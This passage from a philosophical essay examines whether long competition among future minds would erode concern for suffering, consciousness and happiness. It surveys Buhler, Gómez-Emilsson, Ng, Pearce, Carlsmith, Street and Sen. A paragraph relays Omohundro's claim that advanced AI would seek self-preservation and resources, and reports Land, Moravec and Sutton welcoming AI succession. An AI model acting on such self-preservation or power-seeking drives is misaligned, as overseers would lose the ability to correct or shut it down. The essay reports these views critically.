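Cooperation among equals could therefore survive a very long competition. Concern for those who suffer and cannot fight back has much less support, and may even be a disadvantage. In a series of forum posts, *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) compares two kinds of agents. Those with "humane values" want happiness and also want to prevent suffering. "Positive utilitarians", as he uses the term, want happiness and are indifferent to suffering.

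Buhler uses the term "disvalue penalty" for the suffering an agent would have to accept to create as much value as possible. If unrestrained expansion caused two units of suffering for every ten of happiness, the penalty would be 0.2 for the humane agents and zero for the positive utilitarians. Suppose both groups can choose between a fast plan that produces 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and a careful one that produces 90 and 2. The humane agents subtract the suffering, which makes the fast plan worth 80 and the careful plan 88, so they choose the careful plan. The positive utilitarians count only the happiness, so they choose the fast plan and end up with more territory. Buhler calls this the "Upside-focused Colonist Curse".

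One reply, from Shulman, is that agents can expand first and act on their values later. Buhler accepts that this works fairly well for agents who only want to create something good, since they can create it later, but he thinks it works less well for preventing harm. Expansion might involve programs that suffer as they work, and agents who wait can't prevent that suffering. Humane agents would also want to prepare for conflicts before they met their rivals. And they have more to lose if their values drift or someone sabotages their plans, because a project designed to create happy minds might create miserable ones instead.

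These exceptions vary in strength. Settlers could do much of their thinking about conflict while the first probes were in flight. Protection against sabotage would take resources, but a positive utilitarian would also want much of it, to avoid losing the happiness. Suffering programs are the strongest exception if they are the most efficient workers. Shulman answers that a probe has little room for a mind, but this applies only to the flight, not to the factories the probe builds on arrival.

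Buhler adds that people today who worry about suffering often doubt that settling space is a good idea, and that they may object more to causing suffering than to failing to prevent it. Both attitudes would slow them down. The doubt about settling space may be peculiar to a few present-day humans, though he suspects it would be somewhat more general.

Buhler regards the curse as almost trivially true, all else equal, but he says he is deeply uncertain about its size and asks readers for reasons why caring agents might be among the best at expanding. One reader mentioned religious people, who put a lot of effort into worship yet tend to have more children. Buhler answered that religions might have spread less if their missionaries had worried more about the suffering of the people they wanted to convert.

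Another reader cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a society can keep creating knowledge only if it values tolerance, truth and openness to criticism. On this view, a society that corrects its scientific errors would also correct its moral ones. This is a good reason to expect open societies to win while there is still much to discover. The argument is weaker for Hanson's frontier, where technology has stopped improving. A society can also welcome criticism from its members without listening to those it exploits.

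Readers also disagreed about whether selection would make different civilisations alike. One doubted that it would be strong enough to remove all morally important differences between them. Another replied that nobody could guess from a picture of a rainforest which animals live there, but anyone could guess that most of them are selfish. Selfishness is a single trait that selection favours in many environments, so it is easier to predict than a whole set of values. However, rainforest animals do not design their offspring, as future civilisations might.

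Even if concern for suffering disappeared, suffering would not necessarily increase. A reader suggested that fewer caring agents would mean fewer conflicts that cause suffering, presumably because threats to cause suffering work only on agents who care about it. Buhler agreed that this could happen if the winners were indifferent to suffering, though he thought it would not prevent accidental suffering or suffering that was a side effect of useful work. If the winners had come to value suffering, he expected every kind of suffering to become more likely.

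## Whether the survivors would be conscious, and happy or miserable

Winners who were indifferent to suffering might still enjoy their own lives, which would be some good even if their civilisation was terrible for its victims. But they might not enjoy their lives if premise 4 is true, and play, art, love and perhaps consciousness itself use up resources without helping anyone to succeed. Whether this is true of the survivors' own lives depends on what feelings do for a mind and how many resources they use.

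### Pure replicators

Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *The Universal Plot*, gives the starkest version of the premise. He works at the Qualia Research Institute, which studies conscious experience. He defines a pure replicator as an intelligence that doesn't care how its own or anyone else's conscious states feel. It uses everything it has to stay alive and copy itself, even if it or others suffer constantly as a result. Its main advantage is that it devotes no resources to improving the world.

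His formal version starts with an agent that needs some system, such as a brain or a computer, to turn inputs into outputs. The efficiency e(o | i, s, c) measures how cheaply and accurately system s produces output o from input i under physical constraints c. The valence v(s | i) is how good or bad it feels to be that system while it handles the input. The agent's utility, U, can depend on both, and the agent chooses the system with the highest expected utility:

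E[U] = Σ P(i) × U(e(o | i, s, c), v(s | i))

Gómez-Emilsson calls an agent altruistic if its utility rises with valence, meaning how good or bad experiences feel. A pure replicator's utility depends only on how efficiently it copies itself.

Suppose an agent can choose among three designs for a worker, and an altruist simply adds valence to efficiency. The numbers are invented.

| Design | Efficiency | Valence | Altruist's utility | Pure replicator's utility |
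|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Contented | 99 | +5 | 104 | 99 |
| Anguished | 101 | −50 | 51 | 101 |

The altruist builds contented workers. The pure replicator builds anguished ones because they produce about 2% more, not because it wants to cause pain. If contented workers had an efficiency of 102, both agents would build them, and the altruist would have no handicap.

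Gómez-Emilsson argues that pure replicators will win in the long run unless altruism itself makes an agent more likely to reproduce. A society could reward altruists, but a similar society without the reward might produce more efficient agents, who could invade and destroy the source of the reward. He therefore suggests looking for environments where the reward is impossible to remove, or where societies without it collapse before they can produce pure replicators. He leaves the search for examples to a sequel.

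### What the argument assumes about consciousness

Gómez-Emilsson lists seven background assumptions that he says make sense only as a set: consciousness is real, mathematics can describe it, an experience's structure determines how good it feels, pleasure and pain drive all human motivation, physics fully describes what causes what, everyone is in some sense one consciousness, and natural selection operates at every level of nature.

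The forecast that agents indifferent to valence would win does not depend on valence existing, because such agents will choose the most efficient system either way. Even someone who thinks consciousness is an illusion could accept the forecast. Whether consciousness is real does matter for judging the result, because a world without happiness is a loss only if happiness was real. That judgement also assumes that some experiences are better than others, but it does not need an exact scale for comparing them.

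The forecast doesn't depend on the idea that everyone is one consciousness, and Gómez-Emilsson says that whether the idea is true matters less here than whether people can experience it as true. The assumption that pleasure and pain drive every conscious mind fits awkwardly with his definition of a pure replicator, because it implies that no conscious mind could be indifferent to its own feelings. The definition fits genes better, and he suggests that our genes are pure replicators that produced feeling minds as a side effect.

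His formal version is, as he says, neutral between theories of consciousness, but the theories lead to different futures. Functionalists think consciousness depends on the algorithm a system runs, so a mind could move to cheaper hardware and remain just as conscious. Others think it depends on what the system is physically made of. In that case, two machines could run the same algorithm equally well while only one felt anything, and competition would not select for or against consciousness. Whether the winners were conscious would then depend on which material was cheaper.

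### Whether capable minds have to be conscious

Selection would tend to remove consciousness if it used up resources and minds could do equally well without it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that animals could not do equally well without it. *Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng 1995) notes that the human brain makes up 2% to 3% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and consciousness must use some of that energy. Consciousness would have disappeared if it used energy without helping animals to survive and reproduce.

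Ng thinks consciousness helps by guiding choices. Fixed responses work well in simple environments, but complicated ones present too many combinations of circumstances for genes to specify a response to each. The European oystercatcher, for example, has to learn how to open mussels. Slow learners often die, but birds that master the skill can use it on other shellfish too. An animal that can choose also needs a motive to choose what helps it reproduce, and Ng argues that pleasure and pain provide one.

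If this is right, future minds that face unfamiliar problems might need feelings as well. The argument's weak point is that Ng assumes every species capable of flexible choice is conscious, mainly because it is hard to imagine otherwise. Ng also points out that a programmer can make a computer learn from experience, and that learning does not prove consciousness. The argument gives good reason to expect capable minds to have a system of rewards and penalties, but weaker reason to expect that the minds would feel them.

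The philosopher David Pearce argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) that consciousness is fundamental to what organic minds can do. He calls digital computers "zombies", meaning that they process information without feeling anything. According to Gómez-Emilsson's account of the theory, brains use quantum coherence, a state in which many particles behave as a single system, to combine many pieces of information into one experience. This might let them solve some problems with less energy than any unconscious method they could have used.

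If Pearce is right, competitors would keep consciousness for those problems, and minds running on ordinary computers would be at a disadvantage. Gómez-Emilsson likes the theory because it makes testable predictions, but he admits that there is no evidence for the quantum effects and that the brain seems too warm for them. He also notes that evolution could only modify existing brains. A designer with more freedom might find an even better method that is unconscious.

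A third possibility is that any sufficiently capable mind is conscious. Carlsmith suggests that consciousness may come with being an intelligent agent that models itself and the world and can examine its own states. If so, no rival could save resources by getting rid of consciousness without becoming less capable.

In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Carlsmith also defends the view that digital minds can be conscious. He imagines finding that his brain is a computer made of gold. A silver computer that ran the same algorithm would behave in the same way and would conclude that it was conscious by the same steps, none of which depends on the metal. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that the silver computer would be conscious too. He is less sure that the argument applies to real brains, because they may not be computers of this kind, and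 it may be physically impossible to replace their parts one by one without changing how they work.

The thought experiment changes the material but keeps the algorithm fixed, whereas competition would change the algorithm. The argument is therefore a fairly good reason to expect an exact upload to be conscious, but little evidence about whether the upload's descendants would be conscious after a million rounds of redesign. Carlsmith compares consciousness to holidays. A very demanding employer gives workers only as much time off as keeps them productive, and would give none if it could build workers who never needed rest. Bostrom's outsourced mental modules would be such workers if they could do their jobs without any model of themselves.

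### What a locust world would contain

Carlsmith told Forethought that he no longer likes the word "locust", because it is dismissive and assumes that whatever it describes is an enemy. Real locusts and cancers are also poor guides to what the winners of a long competition would be like. Locusts eat crops without planning for the next harvest, and a cancer often kills its host and dies with it. Agents that expanded successfully through space would need excellent ships, a deep understanding of science and very high intelligence.

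An audience member at Carlsmith's talk doubted that such a world would contain much intelligence, because a superintelligence might just release a mindless blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith replied that rivals and unfamiliar problems would probably give smarter agents an advantage, though he accepted that a blight could persist if nothing nearby could beat it.

Carlsmith's interviewer at Forethought pointed out that efficient industry would probably consist of elaborate machines and factories rather than uniform grey goo. Carlsmith agreed but took little comfort in that. He was more interested in whether anything could go well or badly for the "godlike minds" in charge of the machinery, and he said they might not be conscious.

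Carlsmith finds it harder to believe that agents in a locust world would feel pleasure than that they would be conscious. They would still have preferences, though, and perhaps satisfying a preference always brings some pleasure. He also objects to the hope that whatever works well is beautiful, as a gazelle is, because missiles work well and are not very beautiful.

These doubts reflect a general worry that strong selection for power will separate it from everything that used to accompany it. Selection among existing minds would not be enough to do this. Suppose power and happiness both follow a bell curve across a billion minds, with a correlation of 0.5. The most powerful mind would be about six standard deviations above average in power, and we would expect it to be about three above average in happiness, a level that only one mind in 740 exceeds. It would probably not be the happiest,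 but it would be very happy. Happiness would be in much more danger if engineers found a design that kept the power without the happiness, because the old correlation would not apply to the new minds.

Very intelligent minds might make the future better if they could work out what was good and then wanted to bring it about. Carlsmith thinks competition could prevent this, because if caring about the good made an agent slightly less competitive, selection would favour agents that cared less. He imagines an area of mathematics in which being wrong makes people more powerful. Selection for intelligence would usually favour correct mathematics, but strong enough selection for power could produce minds that were brilliant at everything else and wrong about that area.

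### Play and art as signals

Art and play might survive because they signal qualities that are hard to observe directly, such as health, intelligence or the strength of one's allies. Evolutionary theorists often explain these activities this way. A peacock's tail works similarly. It is a handicap that only a fit peacock can survive with, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of fitness. Modern wealth cannot be the whole explanation for art and play, because, as Bostrom notes, people already danced, joked and decorated themselves in the Pleistocene.

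The signal works because faking it uses up more resources than it brings in. Suppose that performing uses up 1 unit of resources for a talented agent and 5 for an untalented one, and that a reputation for talent brings in 3. The talented agent gains 2 units by performing, while the untalented one would lose 2 and so does not perform. Anyone who performs must therefore be talented. Selection could preserve music in such a population even if the music had no other use.

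Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. One is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves do not need. This is probably the weakest of the three, because such minds would still need allies and customers, and might want to frighten off enemies.

He also expects advanced agents to have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. A bank deciding on a loan trusts financial records more than an expensive watch. Future agents might hire auditors to inspect their minds directly. If an audit used up 0.1 in the example above, talented agents who kept performing would waste 0.9 each time. This is a serious objection wherever agents would let an auditor in. Rivals with secrets might refuse, so displays could survive between groups that did not trust each other.

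Bostrom's remaining objection is that a display can be costly and reliable without being worthwhile. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth, and young men have proved their toughness in gang fights. Future signals might resemble a nightingale's song, but Bostrom thinks they could equally be like "the toad's monosyllabic croak". Contests in destruction would prove an agent's wealth as well as a symphony would, so selection would not favor symphonies over them.

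### Whether competition could favour happiness

Even if art disappeared, the survivors might enjoy their work. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, warns readers not to imagine themselves in the place of an uploaded worker who never sees loved ones again. Most people would hate such a life, but the worker might not. Gómez-Emilsson observes that happy people tend to be more motivated and productive. An employer who wanted a billion copies of the best accountant might well copy someone who loved accounting.

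Competition would preserve that enjoyment only as long as it improved the work. In Gómez-Emilsson's best case, differences in how good things feel guide a mind more efficiently than any other method. Pure replicators would then create enormous amounts of bliss without caring about it, and he says such luck would probably make him believe in a benevolent God. In his worst case, only differences in how bad things feel have this advantage, and every mind ends up either unconscious or in agony.

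He thinks it much more likely that pleasure and pain are each useful for some tasks. Animals evolved both, which is some evidence for his view, although the best design for an animal brain may not be best for anything else. He would like to know which tasks favour pleasure, so that people could promote ways of life that depend on those tasks. He adds that this knowledge could be extremely dangerous, presumably because it would also reveal where pain was useful.

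Pearce is more hopeful about biological humans. Once parents can choose their children's genes, he expects them to choose cheerful temperaments, asking "what parent-to-be wants to give birth to a low-status depressive 'loser'?" Each generation would be born with a higher normal level of happiness than the one before.

This could work even if less happy people had slightly larger families, because parents' choices would change their children directly, as schooling did in the Price equation example.

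But parents also want their children to succeed, and the two aims may conflict. Pearce describes mice that learned better after researchers gave them extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor. The mice also seemed more sensitive to pain. He suggests that people who made a similar change to themselves might offset this by adding a gene variant that reduces pain. Without such a fix, parents would have to choose between a happier child and a more competitive one.

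Pearce argues that the philosopher David Benatar's proposal that humanity should die out by having no children must fail, because selection favours those who ignore it. By the same reasoning, selection would work against parents who chose happiness if it left them with fewer descendants. Pearce also expects the improvements he describes to take hundreds or thousands of years, while minds that copied themselves every day could go through 365 generations in a year. His argument for a happier future is a good reason to expect happier humans for a while, but it depends on parents remaining in control of what the next generation is like.

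### What evolution suggests about animal suffering

Carlsmith suggests that people's feelings about a locust-like future might resemble their feelings about nature, which some admire and others find full of suffering. Ng used evolutionary theory to try to work out which reaction to nature is right.

Ng's case rests partly on how many animals die young. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood. If the number of bullfrogs stays steady, each breeding female leaves on average only one daughter who breeds in turn. Most of the other offspring starve or get eaten, and Ng thinks such short lives probably contain more suffering than enjoyment.

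A population of this kind can grow while its total welfare falls. In Ng's example, each adult has ten offspring, of which three survive and have lives worth +2 each. The other seven have lives worth −1 each, so the offspring's total welfare is −1. The population and its net misery both triple every generation. If each adult had five offspring and two survived, the total would be +1, but the population would only double each generation, so its fitness would be lower.

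Ng also asked why animals suffer at all. If starving were mildly pleasant and eating very pleasant, animals would still have a reason to eat. Ng answered that strong feelings take energy and other resources, and that each additional unit of feeling takes more than the last. A moderate reward combined with a moderate punishment would then take fewer resources than one very large reward.

In the model, n animals fail to reproduce for every one that succeeds. Each success enjoys an amount E, which costs C_E, and each failure suffers an amount S, which costs C_S. Selection favours the largest difference between success and failure, E + S, that a fixed budget of C_E + nC_S can buy. The best division of the budget satisfies

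nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of cost would buy. Because n animals fail for each success, suffering uses up the budget n times as fast. Each failure therefore suffers less than each success enjoys, which Ng called a kind of "God-made fairness". But Ng argued from a diagram that the failures' total suffering, nS, would still exceed E, and named this result the Buddhist Premise.

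Twenty-four years later, Groff and Ng (2019) showed in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* that this last step was wrong, because diminishing returns are not enough to make total suffering greater than total enjoyment. The table applies the model to a species in which eight animals fail for every one that succeeds, using three curves that all have diminishing returns.

| How feeling grows with cost | Enjoyment per success, relative to suffering per failure | Totals |
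|---|---|---|
| Cost to the power 1/4 | 2 times | Suffering is 4 times enjoyment |
| Cost to the power 1/2 | 8 times | Equal |
| Cost to the power 3/4 | 512 times | Enjoyment is 64 times suffering |

The power of 3/4 is Groff and Ng's counterexample. More failures mean more animals that suffer, but also less suffering for each, and either effect can be larger. Groff and Ng proved that total suffering must be greater if the square of the function also has diminishing returns, which for the curves in the table means a power below 1/2. They found no clear evidence about whether real feelings meet this condition.

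Groff and Ng suggest that a logarithmic curve may be the most plausible, because perception seems to work that way. People notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as the difference between lines of 100 and 110. With this curve, whether suffering outweighs enjoyment depends on how much feeling an animal's resources can produce. Greater resources shift the balance towards suffering, so creatures with more intense experiences might have worse lives. But they add that a given amount of feeling may take more resources in a larger brain, which would work against this effect.

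The mistake had spread widely by then. *How much do wild animals suffer* (Freitas-Groff, 2019), a blog post about the correction, points out that many articles on wild animals cite Ng's paper or several sources that all rely on it. The post also stresses that the correction does not show that enjoyment outweighs suffering.

Some readers may also have concluded too much from the correction. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, criticises the idea that suffering must evolve to be mild if it is common and hard to avoid. The idea may hold for animals that die too soon to learn much from pain. But in a long-lived species, the few young that survive can benefit from intense pain for years, and the many that die have the same genes, so they can feel it too. Gloor concludes that such models provide little evidence about the balance of happiness and suffering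 in nature, and that studying the lives of individual animals would be more informative.

It seems impossible to tell from fitness alone whether an animal's life is good, because selection acts on the difference between how success and failure feel. Making both feel better by the same amount would leave the animal's incentives unchanged. The same reasoning applies to future minds. In Ng's model, whether life is good on balance depends entirely on assumptions about the resources that feelings require.

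Designed minds might need quite different resources to produce feelings. If pleasure took no more resources than pain, engineers could perhaps build workers whose feelings ranged from contentment to delight, and who would work as hard as those driven by fear. Selection would neither remove nor create such workers. A low death rate would not guarantee good lives either. If eight copies succeeded for every one that failed, the results in the table would reverse. There would be four times as much enjoyment as suffering on the first curve, and 64 times as much suffering as enjoyment on the last.

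## Whether surviving shows that something is good

Premise 6 is that it would be bad if the winners of a long competition turned out to be miserable or to feel nothing at all. Many people would accept this without argument, but some thinkers have welcomed whatever evolution produces, or at least the direction they believe it is heading. Some of them claim that survival is good in itself, others that it is a sign of some other good quality, and others only that it is inevitable.

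### Those who welcome the winners

Herbert Spencer has a reputation for worshipping survival, which he partly deserves. In *Social Statics* (1851) he opposed public relief for the poor and argued that nature gets rid of the unfit to make room for better people. His view in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) is milder. There he calls conduct good if it lengthens and enriches the lives of the agent, the agent's children or other people, and best if it does all three. But he adds that life is worth preserving only if it contains more pleasure than pain, so he treats survival as a sign of goodness rather than good in itself. He thought the sign was reliable because animals that enjoyed what harmed them would have died out.

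Spencer's reasoning explains why eating feels better than starving, but like Ng's model of animal feelings, it doesn't show that life is pleasant overall. Spencer also expected people to keep adapting to a peaceful industrial society until they enjoyed helping others as much as helping themselves. That forecast depends on society staying peaceful, because settlers competing to reach the next star first would adapt to that competition instead.

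Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, went much further in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, after his death. He believed that matter tends to form ever more complex wholes and that consciousness grows with complexity. He thought humans were now forming a layer of thought around the Earth, and he expected their minds to eventually unite with one another and with God at what he called the Omega Point. On this view, evolution's success is both a sign of goodness and practically guaranteed. Carlsmith, who didn't like the book, recounts that Teilhard dismissed the danger of an asteroid because God clearly wants humanity to reach the Omega Point. Without the theology, only the past trend supports the forecast, and Bostrom's objections to the Panglossian view apply.

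The philosopher Nick Land starts from a list of drives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought almost any advanced AI would have, including self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources, because they help with nearly every goal. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's claim that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues that every ultimate goal nature has produced began as a useful means and was then exaggerated. He also thinks that an agent devoted to improving its own intelligence will beat any agent that holds back for the sake of something else. Land's view comes closest to calling power and intelligence good in themselves, and he also considers their victory inevitable. He acknowledges that the process is harsh, writing that everything of value "has been built in Hell".

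Land may be right about where goals come from. Love of children presumably spread because it made parents keep their children alive. But parents grieve for the child, not for lost fitness, so what began as a means can become an end. Land's admirers sometimes add that a growing intelligence would keep creating new things to value, whereas a universe of paperclips would be dead. That claim is more attractive, but it makes intelligence good because of what it creates, and a ruthless intelligence might create little worth having. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately impolite attack on Land, objects to positions that are immunised against reasons. The objection is fair if the winners are right by definition, because no fact about them could then count against them.

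Two computer scientists have welcomed replacement by machines on other grounds. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots would outdo people at everything. He regards them as humanity's descendants, who will carry on its culture, and thinks people should help them and then step aside. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that succession by AI is inevitable. He reasons that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain power. He adds that people can choose to be proud of these successors, as they would be of their children.

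Neither view requires survival to be good. Moravec welcomes the machines because they would be our descendants, and Sutton mainly claims that nobody can prevent them. But death is inevitable too, and few people think that makes it good. Kinship is a better reason, but it would no longer apply if selection removed everything the machines had inherited from us.

### From surviving to being good

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. "This lineage will own the galaxy" does not imply that it ought to, unless we add another premise, such as "whatever survives is good".

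G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the meaning of the word "good" doesn't imply that whatever survives is good. Someone who knows that a lineage has outlasted its rivals can still sensibly wonder whether it is good, whereas someone who knows that a man is unmarried can't sensibly wonder whether he is a bachelor. Moore accused Spencer of confusing "more evolved" with "better".

The open question shows that the two expressions differ in meaning, but they might still refer to the same thing. Water is H₂O, for example, even though people once wondered whether it was. So Hume's and Moore's arguments don't rule out the claim that survival is good, but anyone who makes that claim needs to argue for it.

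Bostrom tests the claim with the example of a plague that kills all mammals. The germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good. It would be no better if the germs could also live harmlessly in birds and so lasted as long as the birds did. This second case is needed because a defender of survival might object that germs that kill their hosts will soon die out themselves.

The plague is a convincing counterexample to the view that survival is good in itself. It is a weak objection to Land or Teilhard, because germs are not intelligent. Bostrom's earlier scenario of outsourced mental modules is a fairer test of their views, because the modules are highly intelligent but may not be conscious. Teilhard cared about consciousness, so he would call that outcome a failure. Land's admirers might not, and it is hard to think of an example that would persuade them.

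Some people make the weaker claim that morality can draw support from evolution, since evolution produced our moral feelings. Huxley answered them in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He pointed out that evolution produced immoral feelings as well, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He concluded that society makes ethical progress by fighting the "cosmic process", not by imitating it. Huxley admitted that the people who fight this process are also products of it, and compared them to a gardener, who is part of nature but keeps alive plants that weeds would otherwise crowd out.

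### Better species and better lives

Even if evolution produced ever better creatures, their lives might not improve. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew this distinction in *On the Darwinian View of Progress* (London Review of Books, 1992). Darwin judged progress by the excellence of the species evolution produced, and many of his followers measured excellence by success in surviving and reproducing. Sen calls this the "quality of species" view. He prefers to judge progress by the quality of the lives that creatures can lead.

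Sen imagines a tribe of tyrants who keep vassals in inhuman conditions. Over time the vassals evolve into useful slaves who can survive almost anything and reproduce extremely fast. Their fitness has risen, but nobody would call this progress. Sen notes that people impose the same arrangement on the animals they eat. Unlike the plague's victims, the vassals are successful replicators and suffer anyway, so the example also counts against the idea that success must at least be good for those who succeed.

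The two views also lead to different actions. If the ozone layer thinned, people whose genes protected them from radiation would gradually replace everyone else as the others fell ill and died, and the population would become better adapted. Anyone who cared about the quality of lives would protect the ozone layer. Sen argues that judging progress by the quality of species instead leads people either to breed better humans, as the eugenics movement tried to do, or to trust nature to do it.

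Sen admits that judging the quality of lives involves human values. So does judging the quality of species, because someone has to decide that fitness is what matters. He warns against crediting evolution with every improvement. If an asteroid killed the dinosaurs and so made room for humans, selection alone did not cause that change.

### The objection that our values evolved too

The engineer Adrian Bowyer replied in a letter to the London Review of Books that people can analyse evolution but cannot watch it from outside as "disinterested spectators". The people who condemn a future of locusts got their values from selection, just as the locusts would, so it is unclear why anyone should prefer one product of selection to the other.

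Sen's essay had already answered two versions of this worry. The first is that reasoning evolved to help people survive, so they cannot properly use it for anything else. Sen replies that colour vision may have evolved for finding prey, yet people use it to enjoy Cézanne. The second is that evolved creatures will be biased in favour of whatever evolution produces. Sen replies that people hate pain even though they know it is useful, and that the Buddha left his palace in dismay at disease, old age and death. These answers show that evolved minds can criticise selection, though their criticism could still be mistaken.

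Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turns the worry into a precise argument. Its target is realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone feels, thinks or would think after reflection. Citrini (2022), in *Moorean Metaethics and Evolutionary Metaethics*, describes arguments like Street's as an outgrowth of the search for alternatives to realism that Moore's book unintentionally set off. The argument runs as follows:

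1. Selection has strongly influenced what people value.
2. If realism is true, this influence either has nothing to do with the independent truths about value or has led people towards them.
3. If it has nothing to do with them, most of our judgements about value are probably wrong.
4. The claim that it has led people towards them is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realists must therefore accept that most of our values are probably wrong, or give up realism.

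The evidence for the first premise is that people almost everywhere value their own survival, put their children before strangers and think they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. In Street's account, selection acted on urges simpler than considered moral judgements, which chimpanzees seem to share, and those urges then influenced what people believed. She does not claim that the judgements themselves are genetically inherited. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own. If humans had evolved the same urge, human morality would probably be very different. Street acknowledges that the details of this account are speculative.

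For the third premise, Street compares people to sailors who want to reach Bermuda but let the wind and tides carry the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. One reply is that people can steer by reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street answers that reflection means testing some values against others. If selection has distorted all of them, the values people use as tests are no more reliable than the ones being tested.

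The fourth premise compares two explanations of why certain judgements helped our ancestors. On the "tracking account", the judgements were true, and it was useful to know the truth. On the "adaptive link account", the judgements made people act in ways that kept them and their children alive. Street finds the second explanation simpler, clearer and more informative. Knowing that a predator is charging helps an animal avoid being eaten, but an independent truth about value poses no such threat, so it is harder to see how knowing it would help. The adaptive link account also explains judgements that many people now reject, such as the judgement that outsiders deserve worse treatment.

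Street concludes that value depends on creatures that value things. On one version of this view, something is good for a person if they would still judge it good after reflecting on it in light of their other values. On this view, breaking a bone is bad because people mind it and would still mind it after reflection. Natural selection explains why they mind, so it is no coincidence that their judgement fits what evolutionary theory predicts.

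### How realists reply

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. Others say that evolution did not need to track moral truth. One realist, quoted in the forum post *Morality isn't objective*, holds that evolution made people "super smart, and then we figure out the moral truths", in the same way that they worked out mathematics. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a mistake about value has no effect as obvious as a bridge collapsing after a mistake in arithmetic.

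The Harvard course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes another reply to Street's argument. This common objection is that the same reasoning would also make reasons for belief depend on our attitudes, which seems absurd. Street suspects that the argument does extend to reasons for belief.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, evolution has given people roughly correct judgements by making them like pleasure and dislike pain. Otherwise, people are badly mistaken, and realists can admit it. The philosopher David Enoch makes a similar argument from the assumption that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards valuing what helps them survive, so their values would be roughly right even though selection did not favour values for being true.

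Enoch's assumption is only a small concession to optimists about evolution, because survival could be somewhat good and still not make up for a life of misery, as with Sen's vassals.

Pain is the hardest case for Street, who answers it with a second dilemma. If pain is just a type of sensation, a drug could make a patient with a broken leg enjoy it, and it seems odd to insist that the sensation would still be bad for the patient. But if a sensation counts as pain only when the person feeling it dislikes it, its badness depends on an attitude. A realist can accept this and say that the dislike makes pain bad whatever anyone believes about it. That seems enough to condemn a future full of suffering, even if its inhabitants had evolved to think suffering was admirable.

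### Whose values the argument undermines

Street's argument, if it succeeds, may weaken people's objections to their successors, but it gives nobody a reason to adopt the successors' values. Those values would also be products of selection, perhaps after many more generations of it, so if selection distorts values, they would be at least as distorted as ours.

On Street's view, people can still call a locust world bad, because that judgement would probably survive reflection on the rest of their values. The locusts might reflect just as carefully and call it good. No independent standard would show that either side was wrong, but humans would still have their reasons to prevent such a future.

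Only the tracking account could give the successors an advantage, because if selection leads minds towards moral truth, more selection might take them further. But the account would then have to explain why true judgements would be useful where the successors lived. Values that helped a band of foragers could hurt a colony at the frontier. If selection favoured kindness among the foragers and cruelty in the colony, it could not be tracking a single truth in both.

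The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families but not why some believe that everyone's welfare matters equally, so evolutionary arguments do less to undermine the second belief. If they are right, impartial concern is the concern most likely to disappear in a long competition, but also the one that selection gives us least reason to distrust. Street could reply that impartial concern grew out of sympathies that selection had shaped. Either way, our judgements about the very distant future deserve some humility, because making them correctly never helped our ancestors have more children.

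### Whether competitors would converge on moral truth

Some people who hope for a good future expect any sufficiently intelligent civilisation to discover what is right and do it. Buhler's post *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, from the same series as his work on suffering, argues that this is unlikely. A moral truth would have to exist, and it would have to be possible to find and recognise. The civilisation would have to find something it took for the truth, be right about it, and accept it even if it was very counterintuitive. It would then have to act on it successfully and never drift away from it.

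If each of these seven conditions had a 90% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all seven held would be about 48%. Accepting the truth may be harder than it sounds. The writer Brian Tomasik has said that a book containing the moral truth would be interesting to read but would create no feeling of obligation.

Buhler adds that competition would work against agents who follow the moral truth, much as it works against his humane agents. In his example, Denmark follows the moral truth and has to make sure that its settlements turn out well, while France only wants to occupy space. France's advantage would be small if rapid expansion happened to be the right thing to do.

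Wei Dai objected that a civilisation might need to be good at philosophy to become powerful. Philosophy helped to produce logic and science, which helped the West to dominate the Earth, and the same skill might lead to moral truths. Agents like the paperclip maximiser would then be rare, or would lose to more sophisticated minds. In the example above, the chance would rise from 48% to 81% if every civilisation powerful enough to settle galaxies were certain to meet the last five conditions. Greater philosophical skill could not help with the first two, because it could not create a moral truth or make an undiscoverable one discoverable.

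Buhler said the comment had changed his mind somewhat, but he thought it required the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines this thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Wei Dai's scenario may not require the thesis to be that wrong, since, as one reply pointed out, natural selection might never produce certain combinations of intelligence and goals, even if engineers could build them by choosing what a program gets rewarded for.

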